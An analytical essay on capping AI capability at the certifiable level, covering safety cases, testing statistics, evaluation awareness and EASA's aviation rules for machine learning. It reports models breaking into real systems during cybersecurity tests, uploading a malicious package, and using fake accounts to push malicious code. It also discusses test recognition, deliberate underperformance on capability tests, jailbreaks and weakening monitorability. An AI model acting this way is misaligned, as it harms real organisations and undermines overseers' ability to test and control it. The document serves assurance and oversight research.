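# Capping AI capability at the level current assurance methods can certify

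## What it means to limit AI to what can be certified

A capability cap is a rule that forbids anyone to train, deploy or use an AI system above a stated level of capability. Capability here means what a system can do when someone uses it well, whether or not it normally does it. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One proposal sets the cap at the certifiable level, which is the highest capability for which current assurance methods can meet a stated safety standard, and raises it when those methods improve.

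Capping AI at the level that can be certified is a middle course between a halt and free development. Under a halt, nobody develops more capable general-purpose systems until some distant condition holds, such as a formal proof of safety. Under free development, each company trains whatever it can afford to and deals with harms as they appear. A cap permits a good deal of development now and forbids systems that current assurance methods can't certify, so the limit could rise if those methods improve.

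METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, proposed an early version of this limit in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Each developer would state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would stop scaling up until those protections improved. In 2024 the UK government announced that sixteen AI companies had promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The text from the AI Seoul Summit (2024) leaves the judgement to the companies, which may proceed "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the related policy of pacing, which means slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up, without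 stopping all development.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. It is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections that each have a numerical strength, or weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for answers that people prefer or that can be verified as correct, as in mathematics and programming.

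Developers then build a system by combining the model with other components, such as a chat window, content filters, web access and software that lets it plan and use tools. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system built around several models. Developers can deploy a system externally, for customers or the public, or internally, for their own staff, and they continue to update it afterwards.

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Over the past decade, most advances came from larger training runs, which made compute a rough guide to capability. Because better algorithms get more out of each operation, analysts also use effective compute, which adjusts for these improvements so that equal amounts give equal capability. Neither measure captures post-training enhancement, which is any increase in a model's capability after its main training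 run, such as from tools, fine-tuning or longer reasoning. Bengio and colleagues report that a growing share of recent gains has come from post-training enhancement.

### Assurance and the safety case

In aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries, engineers often provide assurance through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) applies the practice to AI. A safety case has objectives (what "safe enough" requires), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and a scope (the conditions under which the case holds). The process starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides.

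One illustrative safety case covers a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and open to anyone with a free online account. Under its objective, the risk is unacceptable if the system has a one-in-ten-million or greater chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The case relies on an inability argument, the claim that a system is safe because tests show it cannot do the harmful thing. It includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once the model's gains exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

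Buhl and colleagues do not claim that this sketch would be sound. One difficulty is that no feasible set of tests can measure a one-in-ten-million chance directly, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the reasoning that connects it to the test results. It also depends on elicitation, the effort made in testing to bring out the most a model can do, because poor elicitation makes a capable model look harmless.

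Developers already publish arguments of this general form. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (the danger that a system acts on aims its developers did not intend) rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation Anthropic lists is that those capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

Even in older industries that use safety cases, some engineers think they create false confidence because an adequate case is so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. They also wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities, whose developers could no longer argue that the systems were incapable of causing the harm in question.

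### The rule and its three free parts

With these terms the proposal fits on one line:

C(t) ≤ A(t)

The capability allowed at time t, C(t), must not exceed A(t). A(t) is the highest level for which the methods available at t can show that a system at that level, or at any lower one, meets a chosen safety standard S. The rule becomes a halt if A stays at today's level however good the methods become, and it imposes no limit if S is so lax that every system passes. If S is so strict that A falls below the level of systems already in use, the rule requires their owners to withdraw them.

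Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, uses a very similar model, in which a developer's "capability frontier" has to stay within its "safety range". But Carlsmith's safety range covers what a developer can build safely, while A(t) covers what people can show to be safe. The cap therefore forbids a system above A(t) even if it is harmless, and a dangerous system could pass if the assurance methods are unsound.

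The rule does not specify how to measure C, which methods count towards A, or how strict to make S. Disputes about the cap are usually about one of these choices.

Capability has no natural unit. Bengio and colleagues call current systems "jagged" because they do well on some hard tasks and fail at easier ones, so any single number leaves out a lot. Even when a limit covers only one kind of capability, it can be unclear whether a model has crossed it, including when two parties agree about the danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerned the automation of research and development. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

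The methods behind A are open to challenge in other ways. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which weakens results that would once have counted as good evidence, so A(t) can fall as well as rise. Reviewers' access also matters. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. People who share the same safety standard can still disagree about how much confidence a review on those terms should add, because that is a question about methods.

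How strict the standard should be depends partly on values and partly on the harm done by delay, which the one-in-ten-million figure in the illustration above leaves out. In a later essay, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, warns against very high absolute standards such as formal proof. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would remove both risks, then waiting another year is worth it when doing so cuts the risk from misaligned AI by more than roughly 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on which background risk one counts. Carlsmith expects each year of delay to cut the risk by much more than that for some years, though maybe not for decades. If this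 is right, S should depend partly on how quickly safety research is progressing.

### What a cap can forbid

A cap on training prevents the system from existing, so nobody can steal or misuse it. It is also the hardest cap to apply well, because the developer has to judge a system's capability before building it. A cap on release lets the developer build and study the system but not make it available to outsiders. Release caps matter most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and they can't be recalled afterward. A cap on internal use covers what a company does with models it has not released. Outsiders know little about this use.

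In 2023, METR gave an example of how different gaps in protection lead to different limits. Suppose a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. If its developer cannot stop users from getting such help, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If the developer cannot protect the weights from theft, it should secure them as well as it can and avoid building more models with such capabilities until its security is good enough.

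A cap on permitted tasks restricts what a model may do without changing the model itself. Such caps often target autonomy, the degree to which a system acts towards goals without a person approving its steps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the chipmaker NVIDIA's policy, which recommends restricting functions such as "self-assigning new sub-goals or executing long-horizon tasks". The reviewers gave NVIDIA 10% for its plans to develop assurance processes because it offered little beyond such restrictions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defends the underlying principle that a system's authority to act should depend on the application and its safeguards, and should not grow automatically with its intelligence. Limits on autonomy do not prevent all harm, since a malicious user can exploit a system that has hardly any autonomy, and people or other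 software can act on its advice. Another option is to limit generality, the range of tasks one system can handle. Aguirre's "tool AI", which Carlsmith discusses, would avoid combining generality, autonomy and high capability in one system.

### The argument for the cap

The reasoning runs as follows:

1. AI systems may acquire capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm, through misuse or through loss of human control.
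2. Capability is growing faster than the ability to measure and manage its risks.
3. Where the possible harm is catastrophic, a developer should have to show that a system is safe enough before going ahead.
4. Systems at or below the certifiable level bring large benefits, which a stricter limit would give up.
5. Assurance methods can improve, and researchers improve them partly by studying capable systems.
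6. Developers and overseers can locate the certifiable level and keep below it.
7. Developers should therefore build up to the certifiable level, stop there, and go further only as the methods improve.

The claim about relative speed has broad expert backing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states it outright. The possibility of catastrophe is more contested. METR hoped in 2023 to win over sceptics as well, because if developers stop only when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, a person who expects the tests to find none gives up nothing by agreeing.

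METR's version stops development when there are signs of danger, while a cap at the certifiable level stops it when there is not enough evidence of safety. The results differ whenever tests are inconclusive. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Under the cap, they would first have had to show that the safeguards were good enough. The argument for the cap therefore depends mostly on placing the burden of proof on developers, and doing so risks acting too early. Bengio and colleagues describe this risk as one side of an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

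The cap is a middle position only if assurance can improve. Anyone who thinks no method will ever certify more capable systems of the current kind should expect A(t), the certifiable level, to stay constant, which would make the cap equivalent to a halt.

### What the cap requires

Carlsmith names three "security factors" that map onto the rule. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, and it raises A(t). Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves, and it is used to estimate C(t), A(t), and the capability level the next training run will reach. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it, and it keeps C(t) from overtaking A(t). Carlsmith compares the task to exploring a dark cave where toxic slime covers some of the ground. The explorers find the slime with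 a weak flashlight, melt it with a heat lamp, and must be able to stand still until it has melted.

A developer that cannot tell where A(t), the level that can currently be certified, lies will not stop at the right place, however willing it is to stop. Arguments about slowing AI tend to focus on restraint rather than on this measurement problem. The cap also differs from one long pause. Carlsmith favours applying the restraint afresh at each new level, with a workable way to approve the next step as well as refuse it.

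Whether such a rule is worth having depends partly on whether anyone can match capability to assurance in practice. That requires putting both on a common scale, preferably before training starts, and keeping them matched as users add tools and developers add training. The "evaluation gap" that Bengio and colleagues describe suggests this will be difficult, because pre-deployment test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

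Competition can make a cap hard to keep. In 2023, METR allowed for a developer to continue scaling if it judged the risk from its rivals' scaling unacceptably high and had exhausted its other options, provided it said openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. Under a conditional cap, the developer commits from the start to keep the limit only while named rivals keep it too. Governments face the same pressure. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a state that slows its own AI development alone risks falling behind, so almost any lasting restraint implies international verification.

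## What present safety methods can vouch for

A developer can argue that a system cannot cause the harm in question, that safeguards stop people from using it for harm, or that the system is not disposed to cause harm on its own. Buhl and colleagues thought inability arguments would suit the systems of 2024 and expected developers of more dangerous systems to rely on safeguards or on the system's dispositions. For some small neural networks, engineers can also offer a mathematical proof. Each of these arguments works only up to some level of capability, so the certifiable level for a given harm is the highest that any of them, alone or combined, can support.

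### Inability arguments

An inability argument starts from a list of dangerous capabilities. Testers choose tasks that stand in for each one and try to elicit the model's best performance on them. If the model does badly enough, the developer concludes that it could not do the actual dangerous tasks either. This is the most convenient safety argument because it holds whatever users want and whatever the model is disposed to do.

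A failed capability test proves little about what a model can't do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capability but never an upper bound. A model that can do a task may still fail the test because the testers used the wrong method. In one set of security tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the examples of a common kind of memory error. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

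Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call this limit fundamental. That seems too strong for a model that fails by a wide margin, since better tools are unlikely to turn a model that can't write a working program into a skilled hacker. The problem is worse for a model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task, because instructions and examples in its prompt might supply what it lacks. So an inability argument holds only if the gap between what the model can do and what the harm requires is too wide for better elicitation to close.

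By mid-2026, testers were finding it harder to set an upper bound on what models could do in software and AI research. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound, but could not establish one. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR still believed that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Its evidence included the trend across earlier models, a little information from Anthropic, and weaknesses it had observed, such as poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task.

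In September METR examined a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release and judged it a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks (METR, 2026). METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain. Its evidence for the size of the step came mostly from one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and from Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview. An outside evaluator that relies this much on the developer for evidence cannot make a very independent inability argument.

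Evaluators saw far more internal information for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers cannot check the reasoning. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold, possibly up to threefold, and disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

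A model can exceed one capability ceiling in biology and stay below another. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. An inability argument was therefore still available for novel weapons, but Anthropic had to rely on safeguards for known ones.

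The evidence for Mythos 5.2 was similar. Anthropic gave the model to participants in two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, but he wanted to know what score would have crossed it and doubted that the method would give warning of a model that does. Without a stated score, it is hard to tell how much more capable models can become before the inability argument fails.

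### Safeguards against misuse

In a safeguard argument, the developer accepts that the model could help with something terrible and tries to show that users won't get that help. The developer relies on training the model to refuse, separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, and checks on who may use the model. Testers then attack these defences. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable, which has stricter safeguards and is open to general users, and as Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted customers. When it published the system card, Anthropic had found no critical-severity jailbreaks (ways round the safeguards) for Fable 5.1.

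Such testing can show that attackers of a certain skill are unlikely to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart say this requires testers who are better than the attackers at finding ways through. Testers can have real advantages, such as access to versions without safety training and the ability to train a model to bring out dangerous skills. They lose most of these advantages if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. They may also be less skilled than a hostile state's specialists, whose abilities are secret.

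The ceiling therefore depends on who has reason to attack the model. A state's experts have little reason to spend months getting around a model's filters if it can do little that they can't. But the effort is worthwhile if the model offers them a new kind of weapon, or a much cheaper one. So a safeguard that was good enough for one model can fail for the next, even if the safeguard is no weaker.

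Safeguards have improved a good deal. The UK government reported that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, which gets around a model's safety rules in general, rose roughly 40-fold from one generation of models to the next, from minutes to several hours. But they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. The need for several hours of expert work may deter a casual user, but a serious group could easily do that work.

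These tests also assume that the safeguards are on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic did not run its biological filters on conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Even skilled attacks on the filters would not have revealed this. A safeguard argument therefore has to cover how a company operates as well as how good its defences are.

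### The arithmetic of testing

Where a system is capable of harm, testers want to know how often it fails. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest p that such a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

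If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials the bound is about 0.3%, which still allows about 3,000 failures a day if the system handles a million similar requests daily. One failure among the trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

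The same rule works for hours of operation. To show that failures occur less than once in a billion hours, roughly the standard for aviation's most critical functions, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. A single system would take more than 340,000 years to run that long. An AI developer can run many copies at once, and a million copies would take about four months.

Running copies does not solve the problem, because the copies have the same weights and so the same blind spots. If a certain kind of request makes one copy fail, it will probably make them all fail, and a million copies working on other requests will never reveal it. The 3/n formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. When either assumption fails, the true bound is higher, sometimes by a large factor.

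### Evidence about alignment

Neither inability nor safeguards against users will help if a capable model itself acts against its developer's intentions. The developer also needs evidence about the model's dispositions, which can come from behavioural tests, from interpretability (the study of a network's internal computations), and from knowledge of the model's training and of earlier models. The behavioural tests include situations in which the model could apparently misbehave unnoticed.

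Behavioural tests can reveal misalignment, but a model that behaves well may be aligned or may have recognised the test. Barnett and Thiergart add that a misaligned model might deliberately do badly on capability tests, which would also undermine arguments that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. They hold that nobody has even a theoretical method for measuring a model's dispositions directly. Interpretability has since given testers some view of a model's internals, but a search that finds nothing suspicious may have missed something, just as a capability test may miss a capability.

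The third claim in Anthropic's August risk report is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that appears across many settings. Anthropic cites four pieces of evidence: earlier models did not turn out to have such misalignment, attempts to produce it deliberately through training were somewhat reassuring, the models' actual training seemed somewhat unlikely to have caused it, and an alignment assessment did not find it. Each piece alone supports at most "unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. That adds much confidence only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason, and models that behave differently when tested could mislead both the current assessment and the assessments of earlier models.

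In METR's October review of this part of the report, Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

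If they are right, the alignment case still relied on an inability argument in mid-2026. That argument would weaken as models became more capable, even if their dispositions stayed the same. The review relied on a single internal document, and METR expected different terms in future, so the review is better evidence about the published argument than about everything Anthropic knows.

#### What went wrong in cybersecurity tests

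The incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are useful because they show behaviour with real consequences. In July the company reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had found these cases by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a batch of relevant transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff came across the batch in August while collecting material for METR.

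Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers all four. The same outside partner built the tests and told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued the task recklessly. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The company found no attempt at concealment.

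Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign that the model could reach a real system, so the overall rate of about one incident per 120 million transcripts makes the record look better than it is. The result also depends on how well Claude judged other Claude models' transcripts.

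A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, produced a very different rate. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access, again with the cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the task that affected real people or organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. If none of the 43 runs had included such actions, the 3/n rule would have shown only that the rate was below about 7%.

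These conditions were unusual, so the 21% rate can't be used to estimate how often Claude misbehaves for ordinary customers. The result does show why a failure rate should be reported with the setting in which it was measured. An alignment argument that works for a model answering questions can fail for the same model when it has internet access, a hard goal and no safeguards.

Anthropic raised its overall risk rating as this evidence came in, though its standard had not changed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to catastrophe as very low. By August 2026 the company called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, and in its September system card it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents.

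### When a model recognises a test

Test awareness breaks both assumptions behind 3/n, which are that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, every clean result comes from that one disposition, so a thousand trials are closer to one observation than to a thousand independent ones. The trials also differ from real use, where the model may not suspect a test.

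UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a tester ran 1,000 trials with such a model and saw no failures, only about 40 of those trials would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The upper bound on its failure rate in that condition would be about 7%, compared with the 0.3% obtained by counting all 1,000 trials.

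That reading is pessimistic, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and it may behave the same way in either case. Anthropic's written guidance for Claude encourages it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested or observed. If developers could show that training for this consistency works, a model's suspicion would do little harm to the test evidence. The most important question is therefore how much suspicion changes behaviour.

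Anthropic has partly measured evaluation awareness in its models. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The blogger cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gave almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. The objection is fair, because a reviewer cannot work out from the 43% figure how many clean results to discount.

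XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in their studies of AISI's incident, Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested and saw newer models behave better. They disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The two groups of specialists can't yet say whether the fall in bad behaviour is real, which puts a fairly low limit on what behavioural tests can certify.

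In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, the models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a simulation. Teaching a model to behave well under test would not have prevented this. The model would have had to behave as if the consequences might be real even after its operators had told it they were not.

### Mathematical verification

A mathematical proof avoids the limits of sampling, because it covers every input in a stated set. The verifier takes the network's weights, the set of inputs, and a precise property of the output. A typical property for an image classifier is that no small change to a given picture will change its label. With x as the original picture, x′ as an altered one, ε as the largest change allowed and f as the network, the verifier has to prove that

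f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Many networks use units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A verifier trying to prove a property of such a network could treat these as two cases for each unit, but the number of combinations doubles with every unit added. Practical tools first calculate the range of values that each layer can produce, and split a unit into cases only when that range is too wide to prove the property. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of networks with 300 such units, built for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Later tools can handle some image networks with millions of weights. Large language models have hundreds of billions or more, roughly 100,000 times as many.

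Model size is probably a smaller obstacle to formal verification than defining what to prove. Engineers can write down what it means for a label to stay the same, but nobody has a formula for "does not help anyone build a weapon" or "does not deceive its operators". Any such definition would have to cover what people do with an answer after they receive it. Even a verifier that could handle a frontier model would need a property to prove, and the properties people can now state precisely are far from those a safety case for such a model needs. Verification can provide strong evidence, but only about systems with very limited capability, so it suits small components with one narrow job.

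### Whether assurance is improving

Optimists about the cap can point to progress in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an outside organisation, study the risk from AI agents that they used internally. They gave it access to their best internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. Outside review has also changed what a company publishes. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public report.

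Testing has become safer. UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how staff design tests. AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October. Anthropic's wider search also supports present safety methods, since it found no further incidents of similar severity, as does the 40-fold increase in the time testers needed to break misuse safeguards. Interpretability tools can also detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't mention this in its answer.

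This is good evidence that evaluators see more than they used to and that companies correct some of their mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the level of capability they can certify has risen. Much of the new access revealed problems, and an honest assessor who finds problems should certify less. The 40-fold gain concerns misuse by outsiders, which testers can measure by trying to break in. Progress on a model's own dispositions is harder to establish, because models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

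AISI's December findings are the most direct evidence against the optimists. Developers increasingly rely on one AI system to monitor another's actions and the reasoning text it writes as it works. In May, AISI warned that the conditions that make this monitoring possible would probably erode without effective action. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked those conditions in frontier models before release and found many of them weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

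## How aviation limits machine learning to what can be certified

Aviation regulators already apply a rule much like the cap. The worse the consequences of a part's failure, the stronger the evidence they require, and they refuse approval when no method exists for producing that evidence. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made this limit explicit for machine learning. Its guidance allowed learned components to perform some aircraft functions but not the most critical ones, and EASA would revisit the restriction as experience grew.

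### From the severity of a failure to the evidence required

Engineers list the functions of each aircraft system and work out what would happen if each function failed. A catastrophic failure would probably destroy the aircraft and kill most people on board. A hazardous failure could kill or seriously injure a few of them, or overload the crew so badly that they make mistakes. A major failure would noticeably reduce safety margins, and the crew could easily handle a minor one. The severity determines how rare the failure has to be and sets the development assurance level, which runs from A (the most demanding) to E (for failures with no effect on safety).

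| Severity of failure | Highest average probability per flight hour, large aeroplanes | Assurance level | Learned components EASA would accept under its 2024 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | None |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | None |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | Supervised learning |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | Supervised and unsupervised learning |

The one-in-a-billion target comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them:

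10<sup>−7</sup> ÷ 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour

The target therefore rests on decades of accident records. People who propose numerical risk ceilings for AI companies have nothing comparable to start from.

Testing a whole system for billions of hours is impractical, so engineers calculate its failure rate from those of its parts. If each of two independent computers fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in any given hour is 10<sup>−5</sup> × 10<sup>−5</sup>, or one in 10 billion. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

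This calculation works for hardware that wears out. A software error is present in every copy from the start, so engineers control how people write and check software instead of assigning it a failure rate. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. At level A, testers must show that each condition in every decision in the code can change the outcome by itself. Level A approval is evidence of very careful work, but nobody has measured the software's failure rate at one in a billion.

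Learned components don't fit this scheme because DO-178C relies on engineers being able to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check that code. In a neural network, the code is a short routine that multiplies and adds, while the behaviour depends on weights set in training. Nobody can say which requirement a given weight fulfils. A few test inputs will run every line of the routine but reveal very little about how the network responds to other inputs.

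### EASA's limit on machine learning

EASA set out its limit in the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It would at first accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only below levels A and B. It would accept unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, only at level D. EASA said this was because there was little operational experience and because, for some of the hardest objectives, there was not yet an accepted way to show compliance. One such objective was to bound how far a model's performance could fall on data it had not seen. EASA deferred reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, to a later issue.

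EASA also classifies systems by how much authority they have:

- At Level 1, the system assists a person, who makes every decision and carries out every action. It may sharpen what the person perceives (1A) or help with choosing what to do (1B).
- At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions, but a person oversees it fully and can override it at any time. EASA distinguishes cooperation (2A) from collaboration (2B).
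- At Level 3, the system has full authority. A person monitors it remotely (3A) or is not involved (3B).

The 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2. A recent Level 1 example is FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that organises information and compares options but leaves the decision to the pilot. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) lists it among ten finalists in an EASA competition.

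EASA needs separate scales for authority and criticality because a system that only advises can still be dangerous if the crew relies on it and it is wrong. All applicants must assess safety, security and ethics in full, and the depth of the other evidence depends on both scales. At Level 1, users need explanations they can understand in time to act on them. At Level 2, designers must also decide how the person and the system share authority. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person also needs training, alerts, and a realistic way to override the system and recover.

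EASA proposes replacing tracing with "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data and the training. The developer shows that the data are correct, complete and representative, that the model works on new data, and that it remains reliable in all foreseeable conditions. This depends on defining an operating domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a camera that guides landings, the domain might specify daylight, a minimum visibility, and a range of runway widths and approach angles. Engineers collect training data and run tests across those ranges, and the system has to hand over control when conditions fall outside them.

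An operating domain narrows the question from whether a model is safe to whether it is safe within stated limits, which people have some chance of answering with a finite amount of data. But they still have to choose the right limits. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) defines the domain for a collision-avoidance neural network in finer detail than earlier attempts at the same task, so the right level of detail is evidently not settled yet.

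The guidance also assumes that training has finished before approval. A network that kept learning in flight would gradually become different from the one the authority examined. After approval, EASA expects operators to watch for falling performance and changes in the incoming data, and to control model updates.

EASA published a draft third issue in June 2026. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's account of its opening chapters, quotes EASA's view that artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". The draft does cover large language models, under strict limits on criticality. It also covers Level 3, where a person could step in when the system raises an alert, or an independent system could monitor it.

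### Which rules are final

EASA has guidance on machine learning but, as of September 2026, no final rules. In November 2025 it proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date, but EASA had not published the second proposal as of September.

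The 2024 concept paper is complete but not binding, though EASA can draw on it when certifying individual products. The third issue is still a draft, and EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August.

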